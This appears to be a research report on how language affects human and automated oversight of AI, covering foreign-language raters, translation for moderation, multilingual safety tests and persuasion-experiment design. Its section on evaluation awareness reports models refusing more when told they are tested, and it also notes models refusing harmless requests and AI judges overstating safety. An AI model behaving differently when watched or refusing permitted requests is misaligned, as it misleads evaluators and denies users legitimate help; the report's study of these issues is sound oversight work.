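Influence campaigns already use AI in many languages. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that the Russian campaign Doppelganger had used its models to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, and that the Chinese campaign Spamouflage had used them to produce text in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. OpenAI found no sign that its models had helped these campaigns reach a much larger audience.

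Those campaigns mostly posted text for people to read, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert campaigns now also use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. In the Polish experiment, the AI was not clearly less persuasive when it ignored participants' views and gave general reasons to support a candidate than when it responded to their concerns. This suggests that such conversations need not be tailored to each person, so a campaign could use much the same arguments in every language.

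AI also makes it easier to address people in their native language. A campaign that once had to write to Turkish readers in English, or in clumsy Turkish, can now produce fluent Turkish at almost no cost. Readers could no longer recognize the campaign by its awkward wording, and they would lose any emotional distance that a foreign language provides. So even if people are harder to manipulate in a foreign language, influence campaigns will rarely have a reason to use one.

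## What does this mean for people who check AI output in several languages?

Influence campaigns can use their audience's native language, but people who check AI output often have to work in a foreign one. Human oversight means people rating, reviewing or approving what an AI system produces or does. Paid raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on their choices. Safety testers try to provoke harmful answers and judge the responses. Content moderators decide which posts stay on a platform, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Ordinary users also do some checking, such as deciding whether to let an AI agent send an email or pay a bill.

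### How many reviewers work in a foreign language?

Researchers commonly use raters who work in a non-native language, though nobody seems to have counted how often. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had 21 people judge in English whether a text or picture supported a statement. Most were not native English speakers, and 13 had grown up with Italian, German or both. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) relied on 16 raters, all men from the same country and most of them non-native English speakers. One of the three people who rated English comments for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language, was a native speaker of Persian.

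The answer depends on how researchers recruit raters. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), 99.75% of the crowd raters gave English as a primary language.

Other projects publish too little to tell which raters were native speakers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset for training models on people's preferences, lists the countries where its raters live. About 20% of those who rated coding answers were in India, but that doesn't reveal their native language. *Aya Model* (2024) pooled harm raters who described themselves as native speakers with those who described themselves as professionally proficient.

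More is known about content moderators. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, report that applicants for jobs moderating Kiswahili (Swahili) had to pass an English test. Once hired, they also reviewed posts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to CDT (2024), the American nonprofit that published both reports, Meta requires this of its Kiswahili moderators. Moderators in the Tamil case study had to judge posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language.

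The moderators also had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Such quotas may be harder to meet in a foreign language. In *Native Design Bias* (2024), non-native English speakers took an average of 3.27 minutes to annotate an example, while native speakers took 2.07.

According to the European Commission, very large platforms in the EU must publish information on their moderators' linguistic expertise. That rule doesn't cover the raters who help train AI models.

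### Do native and non-native raters reach different verdicts?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned bilingual reviewers to check the same AI output in either their native language or a foreign one. The largest comparisons of native and non-native raters use comments that people wrote on Wikipedia.

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, analysed three sets of these comments, each rated by about ten people. The table shows how often each group flagged comments that both groups rated.

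| What raters looked for | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 19.95% | 14.40% | 28% fewer |
| Aggression | 23.20% | 16.08% | 31% fewer |
| Toxicity | 16.93% | 11.80% | 30% fewer |

These gaps were larger than those between men and women, younger and older raters, or more and less educated ones.

Confusion doesn't seem to be the main reason. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, looked at 2,547 comments from the personal attack data, each rated by at least six native and six non-native speakers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was 0.46 among native speakers and 0.50 among non-native speakers. If the non-native speakers had often guessed, they should have agreed with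 each other less.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues then trained AI classifiers on each group's ratings. The classifiers trained on native speakers' ratings caught more attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' ratings, and raised about as many false alarms. They even matched the non-native speakers' ratings better than the classifiers trained on those ratings did. Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at recognising personal attacks in English.

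That may be too simple, because nobody knows which comments were really attacks. Liu and colleagues treated the majority's verdict as correct. In the toxicity data, native speakers flagged more of the comments that most raters considered harmless, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how many toxic comments they caught. Some of the native speakers' extra flags may therefore have been false alarms.

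The two groups also differed in more than language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that people from different countries judged the same English posts differently. Raters from Singapore tended to differ most from the others, although schools there teach in English. So culture could explain part or all of the gap on Wikipedia.

One study did include AI output, and it found almost no effect of language. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had 191 people label users' requests and AI responses as harmful or safe, both in English and in translation. They used 50 texts for each of 16 languages, with three raters per text. Agreement between the majority verdicts on the English and translated versions averaged 0.94, with a low of 0.76 for Japanese. Agreement between individual raters was much lower, at 0.33 to 0.48.

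But each rater saw both versions of a text and may have repeated their first judgment. A choice between "harmful" and "safe" can also hide small differences in how harmful a text seems. The raters had to know both languages but could be native speakers of either. The study is good evidence that the translations kept the meaning, but weaker evidence that reviewers judge equally well in a foreign language.

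### Which errors are likely?

Experiments without AI suggest that reviewers might make several errors when working in a foreign language. They might rate harm too mildly, as people did with crimes and the side effects of medicines, or see a technology as less risky. They might also give less weight to broken norms and believe more false claims, as people did with news headlines. A user whose agent asks for permission in a foreign language might be a little too quick to say yes, as people were when they judged their own personality traits.

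How much these errors matter depends on the task. If a rater is picking the better of two answers and English makes both seem less harmful by the same amount, the choice will usually stay the same. It could change when one answer is more helpful but also more harmful, because the harm would count for less. Pass-or-fail decisions are more vulnerable, since a slightly lower harm rating can turn a fail into a pass.

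### How much could a small shift matter?

As a hypothetical example, suppose that harm ratings follow a bell curve, and that reviewers flag every item they rate more than 0.5 standard deviations above the average for their native language. In their native language, they would flag 30.9% of items. If working in a foreign language lowers every rating by 0.2 standard deviations and the cutoff stays the same, they would flag only 24.2%, about a fifth fewer. Out of 10,000 items, they would let through about 670 more.

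The proportional loss is larger when reviewers flag only extreme cases. With the threshold at two standard deviations, the same shift would reduce the share they flag from 2.3% to 1.4%, a drop of about two-fifths.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations between groups of raters is realistic. The same calculation gives shifts of 0.22 to 0.26 for the gaps on Wikipedia, though language may not be the cause of those gaps.

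Employers can't solve this by adding more reviewers who work in the same foreign language. Averaging cancels out random differences between people, but not a shift they share. A majority vote can even make the shift larger. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of flagging a borderline answer in their native language and a 50% chance in a foreign one. If three reviewers vote, the chance that a majority flags the answer is 65% in the native language and still 50% in the foreign one.

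### Would translation help?

Employers could instead translate AI output into each reviewer's native language. This would restore the emotional force of reading in that language, but only if the translation kept the insult or threat.

*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) tested translations from a leaked Facebook document. According to the document, the company used Google Translate to translate borderline posts into English for reviewers to judge. Google Translate had turned a Mandarin post meaning "You go die" into "Monkey", and one meaning "Devious woman" into "thief". The researchers asked 88 people in Taiwan about four original posts and 175 people in the United States about the translations. The US group was significantly less likely to think that "Monkey" and "thief" broke the rules, but more likely to object to "Die loyal fans", a garbled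 insult aimed at someone's supporters.

Four posts is a very small sample, and the two groups differed in culture as well as in what they read. The researchers also excluded anyone who objected to two or more harmless posts, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 12% of the Taiwanese. This may have made the Americans look more lenient than they were.

Newer systems translate better. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used an automatic measure in 207 languages and found that current systems reliably preserve how toxic a text is. However, the measure flags translations that are more toxic than the original, so it could miss insults that a translation leaves out.

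In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), GPT-4o mini translated toxic comments from Singlish, a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore. Its Chinese and Malay translations were almost as good as human ones. Its Tamil translations, many of which the raters found too polite or emotionally flat, scored 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for human ones. But only two people rated the Tamil, and both tended to give low scores.

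Even a perfect translation doesn't supply the background knowledge a local reader has. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked a student from Indonesia and another from Germany to judge 16 Korean comments in English translation. They got 56% right and chose "I don't know" for a quarter. Both objected to a comment that called for "rooting out" pro-Japanese collaborators, which Korean raters had not found offensive. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government.

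Explaining the background seems to help. Three non-Koreans judged another 12 comments correctly 22% of the time at first, and 61% of the time when they tried again with notes that an AI had written from web searches. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the comments a second time. The participants were also reading translations in English, which was a foreign language for them.

### Native speakers and second reviewers

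Native speakers who read the original avoid both problems, but there are too few of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that, for the same amount of content, Twitter had on average only 7.5% as many moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as for English.

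A native speaker may also know little about the place a text comes from. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators in Tunisia sometimes had to review posts from the Gulf, in an Arabic dialect they knew less well. Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, including for Tanzania.

Another option is to have two people review each item, one in the original language and one in translation. Both would then have to miss a mistake for it to get through. But this doubles the work, and the reviewers will often disagree for reasons unrelated to language. Two native English speakers would disagree 17% of the time about whether a comment was a personal attack, according to a rough calculation from the Wikipedia figures.

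The employer also has to decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. If one flag is enough to block an answer, more harmless answers get blocked, but if both reviewers must flag it, the more lenient one decides. A third reviewer could break the tie, but would have to work in one of the same two languages or in another one.

### Automated judges

An AI can review far more text than people can, and it doesn't get tired or upset. But it can learn to be lenient from the people who rated its training data, as the classifiers trained on non-native speakers' ratings did. Kumar and colleagues labelled most of their training examples automatically in English and copied the labels to the translations. A model trained this way can't learn that a sentence is harmless in English but insulting in Thai.

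Automated judges' ratings can also change with the language of the text. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o rated 49% of a set of Lao answers as harmful in the original and 59% in English translation. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 AI experts, reports that moderation errors tend to be common in languages with few digital resources, such as Tamil and Quechua.

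Park and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o judge 171 Korean comments, and three non-Korean students decided only the 28 on which the copies disagreed. This cut the students' workload by 84%. The combined system got 78% of comments right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. On the disputed comments, the students' majority verdict was right 75% of the time, while the individual copies were right 43 to 61% of the time.

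More than four-fifths of the system's mistakes were in comments that no person saw. The three copies agreed on 143 comments and were wrong about 31 of them, while the students got only seven wrong. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but agreement between copies of the same model would still be a poor sign that they were right. Native speakers could check a random sample of the unanimous decisions, which would at least show how often those decisions are wrong.

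### Could emotional distance make reviewers steadier?

Some emotional distance might help reviewers. Reviewers who are less shocked by a text may follow the written rules more closely and be less swayed by an answer's wording, just as people were less swayed by wording in the disease problem. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* also describes research by Oganian and colleagues (2019) on optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate that of bad ones. German speakers showed less of this bias in English or French. Being less optimistic could help a user judge whether an agent's plan might go wrong.

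Distance could also make the work easier to bear. The moderators Elswah and colleagues interviewed spent long hours looking at disturbing material with little psychological support. If it upset them less in a foreign language, they might stay in the job longer and make fewer mistakes from exhaustion, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The evidence that reviewers would be steadier is weak. The non-native speakers on Wikipedia agreed with each other slightly more than the native speakers, but the difference was small and may have had other causes. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* concludes that a foreign language tends to improve decisions when emotion causes a bias, and to worsen them when emotion and social norms help people judge well. It puts crimes and broken norms in the second group, and much of a safety reviewer's work involves judging these.

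Still, a reviewer who is consistently too lenient is easier to correct than an erratic one. Employers could have bilinguals rate a sample of answers in both languages, measure how much the ratings shift, and adjust the threshold for flagging to match. In the illustration above, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 standard deviations would bring the share of answers flagged back to 30.9%.

Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate correction, which estimates the errors each group of raters tends to make. Classifiers trained on the corrected Wikipedia ratings were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with a method that adjusts only for individual raters. Employers who already track each reviewer's habits may therefore gain little from also knowing the reviewer's native language.

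Lowering the threshold for flagging answers works only if a foreign language makes everything seem milder by about the same amount. If reviewers also get worse at telling true claims from false ones, as people did with headlines, a lower threshold would catch more wrong answers only by also flagging more correct ones.

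## How far do safety tests run in English apply to other languages?

Human reviewers can only catch problems in the answers they see, and in most safety tests those answers are in English. Some tests measure the AI model's behavior, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Others measure its effect on people, such as whether they change their minds after talking to it. An English result might hold in Turkish for the model's behavior but not for its effect on people, or vice versa.

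### How much testing happens in other languages?

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. The papers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. About half of those that studied only English never named the language, so readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about AI in general.

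Companies did little better. Of 24 leading models with published system reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) in several languages.

That count is from May 2025, but coverage is still limited. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Public tests for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

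Many of the tests that cover other languages started out in English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 sets of test questions, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consisted entirely of material written in the language being tested. Most of the others mixed such material with translations or AI-generated text.

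Only seven of the 27 safety tests focused on low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train or test a model on. Bengali often counts as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers.

National AI safety institutes have jointly tried to fill some of the gaps. For *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A later exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), translated English tasks into eight other languages.

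Not every country that took part helped decide what to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the first of these exercises, Kenya's team graded the answers in Kiswahili but did not choose the models or define the measures.

### Does the EU require manipulation tests in several languages?

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

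It is less clear whether they have to do so in more than one language. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one of the code's appendices as requiring tests to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects people to use it. Its examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools or better prompts, but none of them mentions language.

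A company that expects millions of Poles to use its chatbot could reasonably conclude from this rule that it should test manipulation in Polish. Companies are also supposed to interpret the code's terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But a company could argue that testing manipulation in English is enough if the model works equally well in Polish. That would be true only if Polish and English speakers also reacted to the model in the same way.

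### Are models as safe in other languages?

In the joint exercise, people judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

The gap between English and other languages depended on the type of harm. The models did worst when a prompt tried to make them ignore their safety instructions. At least one model's responses to such prompts were acceptable only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. One model scored about 8% lower in English than in the best of those languages, and the other about 14% lower. An English-only test would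 therefore have overstated the models' safety in some areas and understated it in others.

Mustafa and Wu cite larger gaps from earlier research. In one set of tests, safety scores were 56% in Chinese and 46% in Kiswahili. In another, models produced harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

These results come mostly from older or smaller models. The AIR-BENCH Live scores suggest that some newer models have little or no gap between English and other widely used languages, but developers can't assume that a good English score will carry over.

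### Do models behave better when they know it is a test?

A model may also refuse more often during a test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The researchers gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language.

Each request came with one of five short introductions. The simplest said only that the model was a helpful AI assistant. Another added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures. The models produced 47,880 responses, and another AI labelled each one as refusal or compliance without seeing the introduction.

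When told about the test, the models refused harmful requests more often in every language. The increase averaged 14.4 percentage points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | English, not told | Indic, not told | English, told | Indic, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
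| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 79.1 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| Average | 77.8 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 89.4 |

When the models weren't told about a test, three of the four refused less often in the Indic languages than in English. When they were told, only Qwen3 did. A safety test that the models recognised could therefore have hidden most of the difference between languages.

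A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at recognising harm. Without being told about a test, Gemma 3 refused 93% of harmful requests in Kannada and 72% in English. But it also refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada and only 1% in English, so it may just have been more cautious in Kannada. Across all four models, mentioning the test raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages, but by only about one percentage point in English.

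In real safety tests, models are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested, so these increases may be larger than those in practice. But a subtler hint also increased refusals. The refusal rate was 4.6 points higher when the models were told that an AI safety team would review their responses than when they were told that the company kept records to improve its service. It rose for every model in every language.

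Garg and colleagues did not test larger models or models that reason before answering, either of which may react differently. They cite a study in which recognising a test had only a limited effect on language models' behaviour.

### Can an AI score the tests in every language?

An AI judge can label tens of thousands of responses, but its labels may be less accurate in some languages. Garg and colleagues asked a native speaker of each Indic language to check 320 labels. Agreement was high in four of the languages, with a kappa between 0.85 and 0.91, but only 0.56 in Telugu.

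In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the AI judge called the response a refusal and the native speaker considered it compliance, so every mistake made the models look safer than they were. By a rough calculation from the published agreement figures, the judge labelled about 150 of the 320 responses as refusals, and the native speaker disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Four requests accounted for 46 of the disagreements, so the problem may be less common with other requests.

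A second AI judge would probably not have revealed this. GPT-6 Luna labelled a different sample of responses and agreed with the first judge about as well in Telugu (0.88) as in the other languages. The native speakers could see the first judge's labels while checking them, which may have inflated agreement in every language.

Other tests also found weak agreement between AI and human safety labels in some languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and agreement averaged a kappa of 0.63 across the languages. In the joint exercise, the AI judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

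The most common reason was that a model gave a warning followed by harmful information. The AI judge often detected the warning and rated the response acceptable. In one case, someone asked whether they could DNA-test a lock of hair from a man they named. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test would require. The judge rated this response acceptable, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the person to go ahead.

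Human reviewers can't always fix a translated test. For the Cantonese part of the exercise, Canada's institute adapted the prompts to Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law.

### Why can't translated prompts show how people react?

A developer might ask a model, in English and in Turkish, to frighten a woman in Izmir into buying a bone supplement. If the model refuses equally often in both languages, its safeguards are equally strong. If it complies, a judge can count the appeals to fear in each version. Neither measurement shows whether she would buy the supplement, or whether the Turkish version would be more likely to persuade her.

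Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about tests that use no human participants. Because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, they measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. In their experiments, how often a model tried did not reliably predict how much people changed.

Researchers translate prompts so that they can compare a model's replies to the same request across languages. But a reply with the same content may seem less frightening, more trustworthy or harder to check when someone reads it in a foreign language, and testing the model alone doesn't measure these effects.

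An English-language test with human participants wouldn't be enough either. Most participants in such tests are native speakers, whereas many people who use chatbots in English learned it at school. People in different countries may also react differently to the same model, as the differences between India, the UK and the US suggest.

### Can an AI play the part of the reader?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI systems to simulate the users. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o try to persuade simulated users to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4o also played the users, whose ages, personalities and other traits came from 300 real people in an earlier study.

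The researchers ran the conversations in Japanese, then repeated them in English. The most successful version of the persuader convinced 250 of the 300 simulated users (83%) in Japanese but 181 (60%) in English. Of the 56 who started undecided, it convinced 50 in Japanese and 20 in English.

The simulated users had the same traits in both languages, so the difference came from the AI and is not evidence that Japanese speakers are easier to persuade. Nozue and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more receptive when it played a user in Japanese. GPT-4o may also have argued better in Japanese. GPT-4o mini, which classified whether each user intended to donate, may have misclassified polite replies as agreement.

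Simulated users are even less suitable for studying how people respond in a foreign language. Researchers could tell GPT-4o to play a Turkish speaker who learned English at school, but it could only imitate such a person. The instruction would not make English harder for it to read or give it childhood memories in Turkish. If nobody has measured how real people with that background respond to an AI's arguments, researchers cannot check the imitation.

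### What experiment would settle the question?

Researchers could recruit people who know a foreign language well and randomly assign them to talk with an AI in either that language or their native one. In each language, the AI would argue for a policy in half of the conversations and chat about something unrelated in the rest. Afterwards, everyone would rate their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

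| Average support afterwards | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the policy | 60 | 60 |
| Neutral chat | 50 | 54 |
| Persuasion effect | 10 | 6 |

The argument raised support for the policy by 6 points among people using the foreign language, compared with 10 points among people using their native language. But people using the foreign language supported the policy more even after a neutral chat, perhaps because of the tendency to say yes described earlier, so a comparison of only the people who heard the argument would show no difference between the languages.

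The experiment should also test native speakers of each language in both languages, as the study of moral dilemmas described earlier did. For example, it could recruit native Spanish speakers who know English and native English speakers who know Spanish. If the AI were less persuasive in Spanish for both groups, the cause would more likely be the Spanish wording or the AI's skill in Spanish than the participants' use of a foreign language.

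Researchers would need to test proficiency before assigning people to a language. If they instead excluded people afterwards for struggling, they would remove more from the foreign-language groups, and the groups would no longer be comparable. They should also check whether more people quit the conversation in the foreign language, which could cause the same problem.

Researchers could add a version in which everyone reads the same prepared arguments, to separate the effect of language on the reader from any change in the AI's arguments. They could write half of the arguments in Spanish and half in English, then translate each into the other language, so that neither language always had the more natural text.

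The researchers could also include some false claims and ask participants which claims they believed. This would show whether people are easier to mislead, as well as easier to persuade, in a foreign language. If participants could look things up, the researchers could measure overreliance too.

### How many people would it need?

The sample has to be large because the experiment compares two persuasion effects, each of which is already a difference between two groups. The number of people needed in each of the four groups is approximately:

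*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*² ≈ 31.4 / *δ*²

*δ* is the difference between the two persuasion effects, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.05), and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 4 appears because random error in all four group averages affects the result. The formula for an ordinary two-group comparison has a 2 instead.

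| Difference between the persuasion effects (*δ*) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

For example, if the AI's argument raises support by 10 points in the native language and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the persuasion effect is 0.4 standard deviations. If using a foreign language halved that effect, the difference between languages would be 0.2 standard deviations, and if it cut the effect by a quarter, the difference would be 0.1.

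The true difference could be much smaller. By the rough estimate from the Polish election experiment, emotional distance might reduce a 9.9-point effect to 8.8 points. With the same standard deviation, that 1.1-point difference is only 0.044 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 16,000 people per group. An experiment with 785 people per group would probably show whether a foreign language halves an AI's influence but would usually miss a reduction that small.

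Researchers could include both native Spanish and native English speakers, half of each group, without recruiting more people if they only wanted the average effect of using a foreign language. But detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in that effect between Spanish and English speakers would take 12,560 people in total.

The researchers could recruit far fewer people if they also asked for participants' opinions before the conversation. Someone who strongly supports a policy beforehand will usually still support it afterwards, and the researchers can adjust for that. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.7, the adjustment would remove about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49), and about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2.

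A large AI company could realistically run experiments of this size. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested 10,101 people, and Google included some of their results in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Recruiting enough bilinguals for these experiments would be harder.
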